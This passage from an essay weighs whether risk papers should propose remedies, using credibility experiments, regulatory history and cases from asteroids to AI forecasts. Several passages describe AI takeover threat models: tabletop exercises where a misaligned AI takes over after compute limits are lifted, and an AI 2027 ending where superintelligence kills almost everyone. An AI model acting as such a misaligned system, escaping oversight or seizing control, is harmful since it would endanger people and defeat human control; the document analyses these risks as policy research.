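Segerie notes that the 7 per cent figure requires a nearly ideal version of the agreement. Two forecasters who imagine different agreements will give different answers even if they agree about everything else, so a conditional estimate is clear only if it describes the response clearly. This is probably the best reason to put the risk estimate and the remedy in one paper, since an author who describes a response in enough detail to forecast its effects has already written much of a remedy section.

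The Plan A scenario has that kind of detail. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported it as a call for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, and Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the verification would work. Each country would send inspectors to the other's data centres, and both would control where new chips go. Plan A estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That is one reason it gives for not letting the slowdown go on for too long. The number of hidden chips needed estimating only because the scenario proposed an agreement that somebody might cheat on, which is much like Finkel's point about knowing what to measure.

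Readers can easily mistake a conditional estimate, such as the risk of catastrophe given an agreement, for an estimate of the agreement's effect on that risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent under careful leaders and 60 per cent under careless ones, and only careful leaders sign agreements. A forecaster could then correctly put the risk at 20 per cent with an agreement and 60 per cent without one, even if the agreement did nothing. Agreements could also look less effective than they are, if governments sign only after AI has become frightening. An official choosing whether to sign needs to know what the risk would be if the same leaders, in the same circumstances, signed or didn't.

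An author can also describe several responses without recommending any. Conditional estimates are therefore a good reason to discuss remedies in a risk paper, but a weaker reason to campaign for one.

### When readers choose their own response

If a paper describes a risk without proposing a remedy, readers may make the risk worse rather than ignore it or look for a good remedy. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that people and groups often bring about the opposite of what they want, which he calls pessimization. Sometimes an enemy deliberately does whatever would hurt them most. In other cases, their work helps people who want the opposite but mean them no harm, or a group formed to prevent something ends up causing it.

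One of his examples is AI safety. People who warned that AI could become dangerously powerful also drew attention to its potential, and several of the companies now racing to build it came out of the same community. Segerie had this kind of backfire in mind when he cited Ngo's warning about campaigns with nothing concrete to ask for.

A critic on LessWrong replied that ordinary failure explains most of these cases. Campaigners often oppose strong forces and lose, and their mistakes do more damage when opponents can exploit them. Opportunists also use any popular cause as cover for what they already wanted to do. The critic accuses Ngo of comparing real campaigns with imaginary ones that never make mistakes, when he should compare them with what would have happened without them. The critic thinks that without the early AI safety movement, technological optimists would have dominated the subject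 and noticed the dangers much later.

Ngo accepted part of this. He agreed that people could use the concept to demoralise campaigners, and said that no one should decide what to do based on it alone. He also hopes to work out the mechanisms more formally, and wrote that failing to do so should count significantly against the idea.

The critic seems right about the comparison, since nobody knows how AI would have developed without the warnings. But someone writing a risk paper doesn't have to settle whether these failures share a cause. If some readers might respond to a warning about a technology by hurrying to build it, the writer has a reason to offer them something better to do. Alexander presents Plan A partly as a minimum standard. When a politician proposes a ban on data centres or a job retraining programme, voters can ask whether it would turn out as well as Plan A. They can make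 this comparison even if they think Plan A is unlikely to happen, but a probability alone would give them no plan to compare the proposal with.

OpenAI's founding complicates the case for including a remedy, because the founders proposed one. In 2015 they announced a non-profit that would develop advanced AI for everyone's benefit. People worried about a technology may decide that it is safest to build it themselves, and a remedy section that recommends this could start a race as easily as a warning without a remedy.

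It matters how bad the worst responses are as well as how common they are. *Counterproductive Altruism* argues that a few backfiring efforts may do orders of magnitude more harm than efforts that are merely ineffective. If 99 warnings each did one unit of good and the hundredth did 200 units of harm, the hundred together would do more harm than good. But a few bad remedies could also outweigh many good ones, probably even more easily, because governments may spend billions carrying them out.

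Kokotajlo's group has seen its own remedy fail in exercises where players act as governments, companies and AI systems. In about ten of roughly a hundred exercises, the United States and China were already interested in an agreement like Plan A at the start. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that these went much better on average than the others. In one, however, governments limited the computing power for AI development but couldn't see how companies used it. Safety research advanced slowly for several years, and then a new administration lifted the limits and a misaligned AI took over. Something like this happened about twice.

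Exercises can't show how often such an agreement would fail in reality, because the outcomes depend on what the players believe about AI, but they can show how it might fail. Plan A considers a related danger, which is better addressed while drafting an agreement than after signing it. If an agreement collapses after several years, the countries could resume the race with far more computing power than they had before. Plan A would therefore let rivals destroy each other's newer data centres if the agreement broke down.

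### Warnings that help the wrong reader

A risk paper can also reach people who want to cause the harm, such as a saboteur who reads a published ranking of weak dams. In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Technical instructions are the obvious example, but general ideas can also be hazardous, and so can drawing attention to facts that are already public.

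Warnings that were presumably meant to prompt better defences apparently got al-Qaeda interested in biological and chemical weapons. In a 1999 memo later found on a computer in Kabul, the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of these weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

A software researcher who finds a security flaw normally tells the maker privately and allows time for a fix, often 90 days, before publishing the details. Careful users can then install the fix before attackers read about the flaw. A risk paper that described a weakness only once a defence was available would follow the same practice.

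However, waiting for a remedy can be riskier than publishing without one. Suppose a flaw has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year while it is secret, and a 3 per cent chance once it is public. If a fix would take four years in secret but one year with publicity, the total risk is about 4 per cent with secrecy and 3 per cent with publicity. If the fix would still take two years with publicity, the risk with publicity is about 6 per cent, and secrecy is better. Publicity does seem to make companies act faster. Ashish Arora and colleagues found in 2010 that disclosing a flaw made the company responsible nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given time.

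The software practice also works partly because a program usually has one maker, who can often write a fix in weeks. Nobody can fix the world's vulnerability to engineered pandemics in the same way, and a researcher who waited for a fix could wait for decades. A remedy can also reveal the weakness. Attackers compare the old and new versions of a program to find what the maker changed, and an author who recommends guarding a particular kind of facility tells readers that it is poorly guarded.

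For a risk of this kind, the author may do best to take the estimate and the remedy privately to whoever could carry out the remedy, and publish afterwards or not at all. This reasoning does not apply to risks such as asteroids or volcanoes.

Information that might help a careless AI developer is sometimes also what outsiders need to judge the danger. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one reader wanted governments to restrict who could learn about new and more efficient training methods, as the United States has long done with military radar and nuclear weapons. Plan A does nearly the opposite, requiring AI companies to publish how they train their systems. One of the scenario's authors replied that such restrictions would have some benefits but would probably make it harder for the public to assess AI's risks and companies' arguments that their systems are safe.

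## The case for leaving the remedy out

An author who has a remedy in mind and can safely publish it may still have good reasons to leave it out. Wanting the remedy could bias her estimate of the risk, and recommending it could reduce readers' trust in her or break her organization's rules. She may also be a poor judge of remedies, or propose one that does harm.

### Whether wanting a remedy biases the estimate

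Someone who wants the government to ban a chemical has a motive to find it dangerous. She can do so without falsifying anything, because the data usually leave an analyst several defensible choices.

For example, analysts often estimate cancer risks by extrapolating from animals given very high doses to people exposed to much lower ones. The National Academies' *The Nature of Risk Assessment* compares five models for doing this, using data from one experiment on mice. The models may fit the data equally well, but they diverge at low doses, and one predicts no harm below a certain dose. Testing more animals wouldn't easily show which model is right. The largest experiment at the time used 24,000 animals and aimed only to find the dose that causes a 1 per cent increase in tumours, while regulators often worry about risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Biologists can rule out some models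 as implausible, but an analyst who wants a ban can still choose whichever remaining model gives the highest estimate of risk.

That discussion is a chapter of the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually called the Red Book. Congress had asked for the study after disputes over saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde insulation and other substances. Some critics wanted a separate organisation to take over the regulators' risk assessments.

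The committee distinguished risk assessment from risk management. Assessment means describing a harm, estimating its size and stating the uncertainties. Management means comparing possible regulations and choosing one, which also involves costs, engineering, politics and value judgements. The committee recommended that agencies keep "a clear conceptual distinction" between the two, but it rejected the separate organisation because it wanted assessors and managers to keep talking to each other and expected a separate body to be slower to produce the reports regulators needed.

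Finkel thinks readers later took the book too strictly. After talking to many of the committee's members, he concluded that they didn't object to assessors and managers working closely together, as long as they kept the two jobs distinct. He partly blames the book, because it explained in detail how to carry out an assessment but not which questions assessors should try to answer. That gave readers the impression that assessors should finish their work and then hand it over to managers.

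Even the conceptual line between risk assessment and risk management is hard to draw. The committee counted comparing the risks under different regulations as management, which would make conditional estimates part of management too. But it also noted that assessors often predict how much a control technology would reduce people's exposure, which is most of what a conditional estimate requires.

A more basic reply is that an author who deletes her remedy section still wants the remedy. Readers who know that she favours a ban, for example, can check her choices with that in mind, but they lose this warning if she doesn't tell them.

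The committee's other recommendations would do more to limit bias. It wanted agencies to agree in advance on how to handle gaps in the data, such as which model to use at low doses, with some flexibility for unusual evidence. It also wanted them to explain their choices in writing and have independent scientists review major assessments. Someone writing a risk paper can do something similar by publishing the method before calculating the results.

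These safeguards are weaker for existential risks. Researchers haven't agreed on standard methods, and many published estimates rest at least partly on opinion. An author can't commit to a method in advance if she chooses her number by judgment alone. The worry about bias is therefore most serious for estimates of this kind, which are the most common in the field.

### Bodies that inform policy without recommending it

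Some authors aren't free to recommend anything. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for 195 member governments, requires its reports to be neutral on policy. A directive bars US intelligence analysts from shaping their assessments to support a policy. The *International AI Safety Report*, written by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI without recommending specific policies.

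The main benefit of leaving the remedy out is that it makes agreement easier. Government delegates approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, so oil exporters and low-lying island states end up accepting the same text. They would be very unlikely to do so if the text called for a carbon tax. Once a government has approved a summary, it also can't easily dispute the science in later negotiations.

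Intelligence agencies benefit when analysts don't recommend policies, because an analyst who had recommended one would have a stake in its success and might be slow to report that it was failing.

The rule also has drawbacks. According to a Massey University commentary, when scientists stay out of advocacy, interest groups take their place, often with less evidence for what they propose. Neutrality doesn't keep politics out of the text either. In 2014 governments removed charts that grouped countries by income from the summary of an IPCC report on cutting emissions, although the charts stayed in the full report.

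But a neutral report can still discuss remedies in detail. One of the IPCC's three working groups deals entirely with ways to limit climate change. In 2022 it reported that measures costing $100 or less per tonne of carbon dioxide could cut global emissions by at least half of their 2019 level by 2030. It compared the potential of dozens of them but didn't say which ones governments should adopt. US intelligence analysts sometimes do something similar, called opportunity analysis, in which they point out where a government could influence events but leave the decision to officials.

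These rules therefore allow authors to describe a remedy but not to recommend one. They are also a poor model for university researchers and think tanks, whose papers don't need line-by-line approval from governments. Such authors would accept the drawbacks of neutrality without gaining the government agreement that makes it worthwhile for the IPCC.

### Whether scientists lose trust when they recommend policies

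Scientists often worry that recommending a policy will damage their credibility. *Advocacy*, which draws on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes the worry that the public might trust them less from the worry that their colleagues might doubt they can still do objective work. Nearly all the experiments concern the public's trust.

The best-known study was published by John Kotcher and colleagues in 2017. It had 1,235 American participants, according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*. Participants read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and a Facebook post in which he promoted an interview he had given. Depending on the version of the post, he discussed new evidence, set out the risks and benefits of several policies, called for action without saying what kind, or supported a specific policy.

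In The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, one of the researchers reports that Wilson was about as credible when he called for lower carbon emissions from coal-fired power plants as when he only discussed evidence. He lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power plants. Both proposals were specific, so specificity can't explain the difference. The researchers point to the controversy over nuclear power. Participants may also have thought that a climate scientist had no special knowledge of it.

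The test was mild because participants saw only a short post, not the interview it promoted. The climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the study in a commentary quoted by *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), but warned scientists not to treat it as a "green light" to say anything they liked.

*Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) tested more topics on 2,453 Americans. This time, Wilson wrote a newspaper article about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Some participants read only about the danger. Others also read a mild proposal, such as a law requiring signs about hand washing, or a stronger one, such as a law requiring everyone to get a flu shot each year. The table shows how each proposal changed his credibility on an eight-point scale, using the corrected figures from *Correction* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2019).

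| Topic | Mild proposal | Stronger proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38 |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| Severe weather | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| Climate change | +0.30 | −0.01 |

Only the changes of 0.26 or more are statistically significant, and three of those four are increases. The one significant loss, for compulsory flu shots, is about a quarter of a standard deviation.

Participants thought the stronger climate proposal was nearly as controversial as compulsory flu shots (3.51 and 3.64 out of 5), but it had almost no effect on Wilson's credibility, so controversy alone doesn't explain the pattern. What they thought of his motives may matter more. When he proposed compulsory flu shots, they were less inclined to think he wanted to inform or serve the public, and more inclined to think his political views had motivated him. They didn't rate him lower for trying to persuade them,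 and in the flu and climate versions, people who thought he was doing so rated him slightly higher.

More recent experiments with ordinary recommendations have found little or no harm. In *Using Normative Language When Describing Scientific Findings*, Agley, Xiao and colleagues (2023) showed 1,526 Americans a post about a study of face masks and Covid-19. Half also read the study's recommendation that everyone start wearing masks immediately. The recommendation made no overall difference to readers' trust. There was some sign that it raised liberals' trust in the post's author and lowered conservatives', but the researchers checked five measures for a political split, and at least one of five independent tests would give a result this strong by chance almost one time in five.

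van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, gave 996 Dutch adults a text about replacing garden tiles with plants. The scientist was more credible when he urged readers to get rid of their tiles, mainly because they thought he cared more about society. But he also mentioned that he had removed his own tiles, and readers may have liked him for that. Those who read the advocating version were no more likely to feel called to action, which is a disappointing result for anyone who hopes that a recommendation will produce some.

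Disruptive protest harms a scientist's credibility more than conventional advocacy does. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, asked Americans to compare an activist scientist with one who was not an activist. A scientist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians seemed slightly less competent than the non-activist (by 0.15 standard deviations), and people agreed with the two about equally. The difference in perceived competence was much larger (0.63) for a scientist arrested for blocking a railway. Participants also had less confidence in that scientist's findings and slightly less trust in other researchers in her field. Each participant read about both scientists, which may have made the contrast more noticeable than it would be in real life.

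In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) found no loss of credibility among 2,856 Americans when a scientist joined a protest. But Thürmer and colleagues point out that Dablander and colleagues compared joining a protest with endorsing it, not with staying out of it.

Endorsing a political candidate can also reduce trust in a journal. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* reports that learning of the journal's endorsement of Joe Biden lowered Donald Trump supporters' trust in *Nature* and, to a smaller extent, in US scientists in general. Biden supporters showed no significant gain in trust in US scientists to offset this.

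An author can therefore probably recommend better monitoring or a reporting rule without losing the public's trust. The experiments are less reassuring about compulsory measures, and many remedies for existential risk, such as a worldwide limit on computing power, are compulsory. Solution aversion is another reason for caution, because readers who dislike the remedy may doubt both the author and the risk.

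None of these studies tested officials or measured other scientists' doubts about an author. Officials may judge an author partly by what other scientists think of her, so her colleagues' doubts could matter more than the public's.

### Measuring a risk and designing a law

Few people know enough both to estimate the chance that a laboratory accident starts a pandemic and to write a law to prevent one. The estimate requires knowledge of infections, safety equipment and human error. Writing the law also requires knowing which agency has the power to inspect laboratories, what inspections cost, and how a laboratory might avoid them.

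A weak proposal can also discredit a sound estimate. A reader who finds an obvious mistake in the remedy section may reasonably doubt the rest of the paper, and an opponent who can't fault the estimate can attack the proposal instead. Suppose 20 officials in 100 would act on an estimate alone, 40 if it came with a good proposal, and 5 if it came with a bad one. The author should then include her proposal only if it has more than about a 43 per cent chance of being good. She may overestimate that chance, because people who know little about drafting laws often don't know what can go wrong.

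Readers don't reliably notice when an author is writing outside her expertise. *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise* describes an experiment in which 1,776 people read about someone who had written a book on abortion. They trusted an author with a medical degree and long research experience more than one with an engineering degree and less experience, but whether the author shared their view of abortion affected their trust more than twice as much. Some readers may therefore accept a bad proposal because they like it, and others may reject a good estimate because they dislike the accompanying proposal.

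The objection to leaving the remedy out is that people who measure a risk often know something lawyers don't. An author who has built a fault tree knows what a remedy would have to prevent, and she can describe that without drafting a law. For instance, she could report that most of the risk comes from workers who leave the laboratory without knowing they are infected, and that daily testing would catch most of them, while leaving others to decide who should pay for the tests.

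She can also recruit a co-author who has drafted regulations. This is harder for obscure dangers, where there may be no specialist to ask.

### Remedies that do harm

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that research on existential risk carries a response risk of its own, because the field might recommend policies that make a catastrophe more likely. They worry that governments could use a threat of extinction to justify almost anything, whereas Finkel worried about one chemical replacing another.

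Cremer and Kemp mainly criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which they consider the most influential in the field. Its followers value a future in which humanity has developed its technology as far as possible, so they count a permanent failure to get there as an existential catastrophe, even if people live well for another billion years. Cremer and Kemp think this leads to a trap, because if giving up dangerous technology is itself a catastrophe, humanity has to develop it and then find some drastic way to control it.

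The main example used by people who favour leaving the remedy out is Nick Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a 2019 paper on inventions that could let a few people destroy civilisation. Bostrom discussed a surveillance system in which everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, and officials could send police or drones to stop a suspect. In a box on policy implications, he wrote that coping with such inventions would require real-time surveillance of the whole world, in some cases before the invention existed.

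Bostrom's claim is conditional on such inventions existing, but Cremer and Kemp fear that an aspiring autocrat could use it anyway. The condition would be easy to leave out, much as journalists left out that Stern had only assumed his extinction risk.

Cremer and Kemp also give historical examples. The United States adopted the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance and detention, 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The threat of a sudden nuclear war helped justify giving the president alone the power to launch nuclear weapons. They add that in one study of natural disasters, more people died where governments had used more emergency powers, even after adjusting for the size and severity of the disaster. That is only a correlation, and governments may use more emergency powers when they are already coping badly.

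These examples are a good reason to be careful about which remedy to propose, but a weaker reason to propose none. Congress passed the Patriot Act in response to an attack, not a risk paper. If frightened governments tend to seize emergency powers, as Cremer and Kemp believe, an estimate of extinction risk with no remedy could be more dangerous than one with a moderate remedy, because it leaves officials to follow that tendency. Cremer and Kemp also don't ask researchers to leave remedies out. They want researchers to take bans and moratoriums on dangerous technology more seriously, and they want assemblies of ordinary citizens to discuss and approve proposals before governments adopt them.

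Another worry is that a government will adopt a poor policy early and then be unable to get rid of it. Suppose a new law has a 60 per cent chance of doing 1 unit of good a year and a 40 per cent chance of doing 1 unit of harm, and everyone will know which after two years. The expected results over ten years are:

| What the government does | Expected good |
|---|---|
| Passes the law now and never repeals it | 2.0 |
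| Waits two years, then passes it only if it would do good | 4.8 |
| Passes it now and repeals it after two years if it does harm | 5.2 |

Acting early is better than waiting only if the government would repeal a harmful law at least seven times out of eight.

The calculation assumes that the government will be just as willing to act in two years. If there were only a 40 per cent chance of that, waiting would be worth 1.92, slightly less than passing the law now and being unable to undo it. The calculation also leaves out the chance that the disaster happens during the wait. Finally, it assumes that people will learn as much without the law as with it, which is unlikely if the law requires companies to report accidents.

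An author worried about this can propose a law that expires unless the legislature renews it. An expiry date makes repeal easier but not certain. Congress set expiry dates for several of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers and then repeatedly extended them.

### Options, companion papers and named decisions

An author can discuss remedies without recommending one. In his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*, the political scientist Roger Pielke describes four roles for scientists. A pure scientist publishes findings without considering how anyone will use them, and a science arbiter answers officials' factual questions. An issue advocate argues for a particular choice, while an honest broker sets out the range of choices and leaves the decision to others.

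An honest broker's remedy section would list several options with their costs and likely effects, without ranking them. Kotcher and colleagues tested a version of this by having Wilson discuss the risks and benefits of several policies, and he kept his credibility. But he also kept it when he supported cutting emissions from coal plants, so listing options protected his credibility no better than making a fairly popular recommendation.

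Someone who lists options still has some influence over the choice. They can leave out the strongest rival to the option they prefer, or include an unreasonably expensive one to make theirs look moderate. A long list is also less useful to a busy official, who may want to know which option to look at first.

Alternatively, different authors could write a companion paper about remedies. The first team can publish its estimate, or at least commit to its method, before the second team settles on a proposal, which makes it harder to adjust the estimate to suit the remedy. The second team can include people who have drafted laws. If readers hate the proposal, they have less reason to blame the people who made the estimate.

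If the remedy is left to a second paper, that paper may never be written, or may come out a year after officials have lost interest. The two teams could avoid this by publishing on the same day and mentioning both papers in each summary. Separating the papers also achieves little if the same campaign group pays for both and publishes the risk estimate only when it supports the proposed remedy.

Finally, the author can state which decisions her estimate bears on. In the earlier ventilation example, she could write that ventilation is worth its cost if the risk is above 1 per cent, and that she puts the risk at 2 to 5 per cent. This shows why the number matters without telling the official what to do. But any reader can draw the conclusion, so someone who hates the idea may react as if she had recommended it. If nobody has a remedy yet, she can say only that the estimate bears on whether to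 fund a search for one.

These approaches deal with different objections:

| Objection | Unranked options | Companion paper | Named decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Partly, since the author picks the options | Mostly, if the estimate comes first and the teams are independent | Partly, since the author picks the decisions |
| Mandate | Yes, if the body may describe policies | Yes, if another body publishes it | Usually |
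| Credibility | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly |
| Competence | Partly, since someone must judge each option's effects | Yes, with the right authors | Partly, since the author needs the remedy's cost and effect |
| Response risk | Partly, if the list includes each option's possible harms | No, unless the second team looks for harms | Partly, if the costs include possible harms |

An author could also name the decisions that her estimate bears on, and a second team could set out the options for each without ranking them. The official would then have most of what she needs, but she would have to rank the options herself, perhaps in the half-hour she has for the subject that year.

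## Warnings compared by whether they had a number and a remedy

If officials mainly act on warnings that contain both an estimate and a remedy, their responses to real warnings should show it. Of the six warnings compared here, two concern AI, and the others concern asteroids, volcanic eruptions, pandemics, and a kind of organism that nobody has made yet.

### Asteroids

In 1990 the US House of Representatives asked NASA to study how to find asteroids that might hit the Earth and how to stop them. NASA gave the two jobs to different groups. The detection group, led by the astronomer David Morrison, published *The Spaceguard Survey* in January 1992. The group estimated that objects large enough to cause a global catastrophe hit the Earth between once and several times in a million years. They proposed a network of six telescopes that would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a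 year to run, or about $300 million over the planned 25 years.

The other group discussed ways to deflect an asteroid, including nuclear explosives. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that anyone who could steer an asteroid away from the Earth could also steer one towards it. A separate report covered the telescopes, so people could support them without accepting the use of nuclear explosives.

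NASA didn't take up the plan straight away. In July 1994, fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left dark marks that amateurs could see through small telescopes. The same month, a House committee asked NASA for a new survey plan. In 1998, six years after Morrison's report, NASA committed to finding, within ten years, 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids at least 1 kilometre across. It reached that target around 2011.

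Spending grew slowly and then quickly. NASA's budget for this work was $4 million in 2009 and $40 million in 2014, according to its inspector general. For 2025 NASA requested about $277 million for planetary defence, much of it for a new space telescope. It also spent about $325 million on DART, a test of whether crashing a spacecraft into an asteroid would change the asteroid's orbit. In September 2022, thirty years after the original warning, DART hit a small asteroid and changed its orbit. The work is still unfinished. Congress told NASA in 2005 to find 90 per cent of asteroids at least 140 metres across by 2020, but astronomers had found fewer than half of them by then.

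The remedy Morrison's group proposed was mostly measurement. When astronomers track a large asteroid and find that it will miss the Earth, the estimated risk falls without anyone moving the asteroid. Few other dangers work like this, so we may not learn much from the success of asteroid surveys about remedies that require people to change what they do.

Astronomers have also agreed in advance how to respond to some risk estimates. The Torino scale, which Richard Binzel of MIT devised and an international meeting adopted in 1999, ranks a possible impact from 0 to 10 by its probability and energy. In January 2025 the asteroid 2024 YR4 reached level 3, which calls for officials' attention if the possible impact is less than a decade away. The estimated chance of an impact in 2032 had passed 1 per cent, the threshold at which an international network of observatories had agreed to issue a warning,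 and the network issued one within days. The estimate peaked at 3.1 per cent in February, and further observations then practically ruled out an impact with the Earth.

### Large volcanic eruptions

In a 2022 article in *Nature*, Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani used traces of past eruptions in ice cores to estimate the chance of a magnitude-7 eruption this century at about one in six. The most recent eruption of that size, at Tambora in Indonesia in 1815, cooled much of the world and ruined harvests in Europe and North America. Cassidy and Mani complained that governments spent hundreds of millions of dollars on defending Earth against asteroids and comets but had no coordinated programme for large eruptions, which were far more likely than impacts.

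The proposals included better records of past eruptions, a dedicated monitoring satellite, more help for communities to prepare, and research into ways to counteract the cooling an eruption causes. Most of these would help people prepare for an eruption or escape it. Only the research on cooling might lead to a way to reduce the worldwide effect, and nobody knows whether that would work or what side effects it would have.

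People who live near a volcano have a much better remedy, which is to evacuate. In 1991 Philippine and American geologists forecast that Mount Pinatubo would erupt, and the authorities evacuated tens of thousands of people. The US Geological Survey estimates that this saved at least 5,000 lives. Officials respond quickly to volcanologists' warnings when they have days to act and know what to do, but much less when the warning is a probability for the century.

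In 2019 Congress told the US Geological Survey to build a national early-warning system for volcanoes and authorised up to $55 million for it over five years. Even the full amount would average only $11 million a year, a twenty-fifth of what NASA requested for planetary defence. Part of the gap comes from the price of space telescopes, so it is an imperfect measure of how much governments care about each risk.

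### Pandemics before 2020

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, set up by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, published *A World at Risk* in September 2019. It warned that a fast-moving respiratory pandemic could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5 per cent of the world economy. It also asked governments and international bodies to take seven actions and gave dates by which they should show progress.

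The Board said how bad such a pandemic could be, but its headline figures didn't include a probability. A commission convened by the US National Academy of Medicine had come closer to a full risk estimate in January 2016. It put the average loss from pandemics at about $60 billion a year and recommended spending an extra $4.5 billion a year on preparation. On those figures, the spending would pay for itself if it reduced the average loss by 7.5 per cent.

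Governments had almost no time to act on *A World at Risk* before the first known cases of Covid-19 appeared about three months later, so their response to earlier warnings is better evidence. In October 2016 the UK government rehearsed a severe flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and drew 22 lessons from it. By June 2020 the government had fully dealt with eight of them. Officials had for years ranked pandemic flu among the most serious risks on the national list, so they had an estimate of the risk, and they also had a set of remedies written by their own staff.

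Some of the failure was in the analysis. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in 2024 that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans assumed flu. The measures of preparedness were also misleading. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first, with 83.5 out of 100, but the US then had one of the highest Covid death rates among rich countries. So officials who had carried out every recommendation would probably have done better, but they might still have done badly.

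### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things exist in only one of two mirror-image forms. Mirror life would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made such an organism, but in December 2024 Kate Adamala and 37 co-authors warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could do extraordinary harm to people, animals and plants. They thought such bacteria were at least a decade away.

"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" gave no probability of a catastrophe. It recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, and that funders make clear they won't support the attempt, unless convincing evidence emerges that it would be safe. It didn't call for a halt to research on individual mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs.

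Some people complied before the article appeared, including Adamala, who gave up her own work towards a mirror cell. In 2025 scientists met in California, Paris and Manchester to discuss where the limits should be, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on mirror cells. These steps are voluntary, and the committee's recommendation doesn't bind any government. Stopping was also easy because nobody could have built a mirror cell within ten years.

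The break-even calculation suggests why a missing probability mattered so little. Suppose, using invented figures, that giving up mirror bacteria would cost $1 billion in lost benefits, a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, and a moratorium would halve the risk. The break-even probability would be 1 in 50,000. Someone who accepted these figures could support the moratorium without knowing whether the true risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

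### An AI forecast without recommendations

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story about how AI might develop over the following few years. In one ending, companies race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), which kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, a committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to slow down, and researchers make the AI safe.

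The scenario gives many numbers, such as each company's computing power, but an official couldn't easily get a risk estimate from it. The team chose 2027 because they considered it the likeliest single year for AI to match people at most mental work, though their median forecasts were later. In the AI Futures Project's *What you can do about AI 2027*, one team member gives a median of roughly 2032 and a chance of about 15 to 20 per cent by 2027. In an interview with Sun (2025), *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo said that events were extremely unlikely to happen exactly as described.

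*AI 2027* deliberately leaves out recommendations. Its introduction says the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that the goal was predictive accuracy. A footnote adds that people sometimes mix predictions with recommendations in the hope that the prediction will come true, and that *AI 2027* is emphatically not doing this. This is close to the worry that wanting a remedy will bias an estimate. There was also a practical reason. The team had tried to write an ending closer to what they wanted, in which the United States and China sign a treaty to pause AI development, but found it hard to make it feel realistic.

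Some readers saw a recommendation in AI 2027 anyway. One critic called it an advocacy document because readers choose between a good ending with a green button and a bad one with a red button. In the good ending, the president uses emergency powers to shut down the projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to the leading company. AI 2027 states that its authors don't endorse many of the actions in that ending. But it left out the remedy they wanted, so readers could assume they supported the one in the good ending.

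According to 80,000 Hours, the forecast still reached millions of people, including the US vice-president, JD Vance. This is evidence against the strong form of premise 2, that officials pass over a warning with no action attached. But the forecast also had help that most risk papers lack. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast had correctly predicted $100 million training runs and limits on AI chip exports, so readers had a reason to trust him. Five people worked full-time on *AI 2027* for more than half a year, and Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote it to be more engaging.

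Sun mentions Jessica Dai and Saffron Huang's argument that the scenario made disaster seem inevitable and obscured people's power to prevent it. If they are right, the scenario resembled a fear appeal without efficacy information. Kokotajlo took more seriously the objection that AI companies might quote the scenario to raise money and justify cutting corners. He replied that the companies would have found some other justification, and that if a bus is heading for a cliff, it makes no sense to keep quiet in case the driver accelerates.

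Other people supplied remedies. Center for AI Policy's *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* used the forecast to promote the organisation's recommendations for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Kokotajlo's group published a list of general aims, such as detailed safety cases from companies and coordination between the United States and China, and left detailed advice for its next project. It is hard to identify a government action that the forecast caused, though an official who read it might have acted differently later without saying why.

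### The same group's plan

In October 2025 the group explained why that next project would recommend a course of action. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals sound good until someone tries to write a plausible story in which they help. One example is a law making AI companies liable for the damage they cause. Suppose a company has an AI it doesn't fully trust and a Chinese rival two months behind. The company may lose control of the AI if it continues, but it loses its lead if it stops. The threat of a lawsuit does little to settle that choice, although it might have prevented some risky products earlier.

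The exercise changed the group's priorities. They wanted the two governments to agree on a pause before AI reached a certain level, but realised that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist yet, so they added an urgent programme to develop it. They might have missed the need for this if they had only estimated the risk or only listed policies.

They published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. Its central proposal is the verified slowdown described earlier, and it came with estimates of the risk with and without such an agreement. The scenario delays superintelligence until 2040 while other companies and countries catch up with the leaders. According to 80,000 Hours, the first equipment for checking compliance would cost less than $10 billion. The United States might also build new data centres in Mongolia, and China might build them in Canada, so that either country could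 destroy the other's data centres without attacking its territory.

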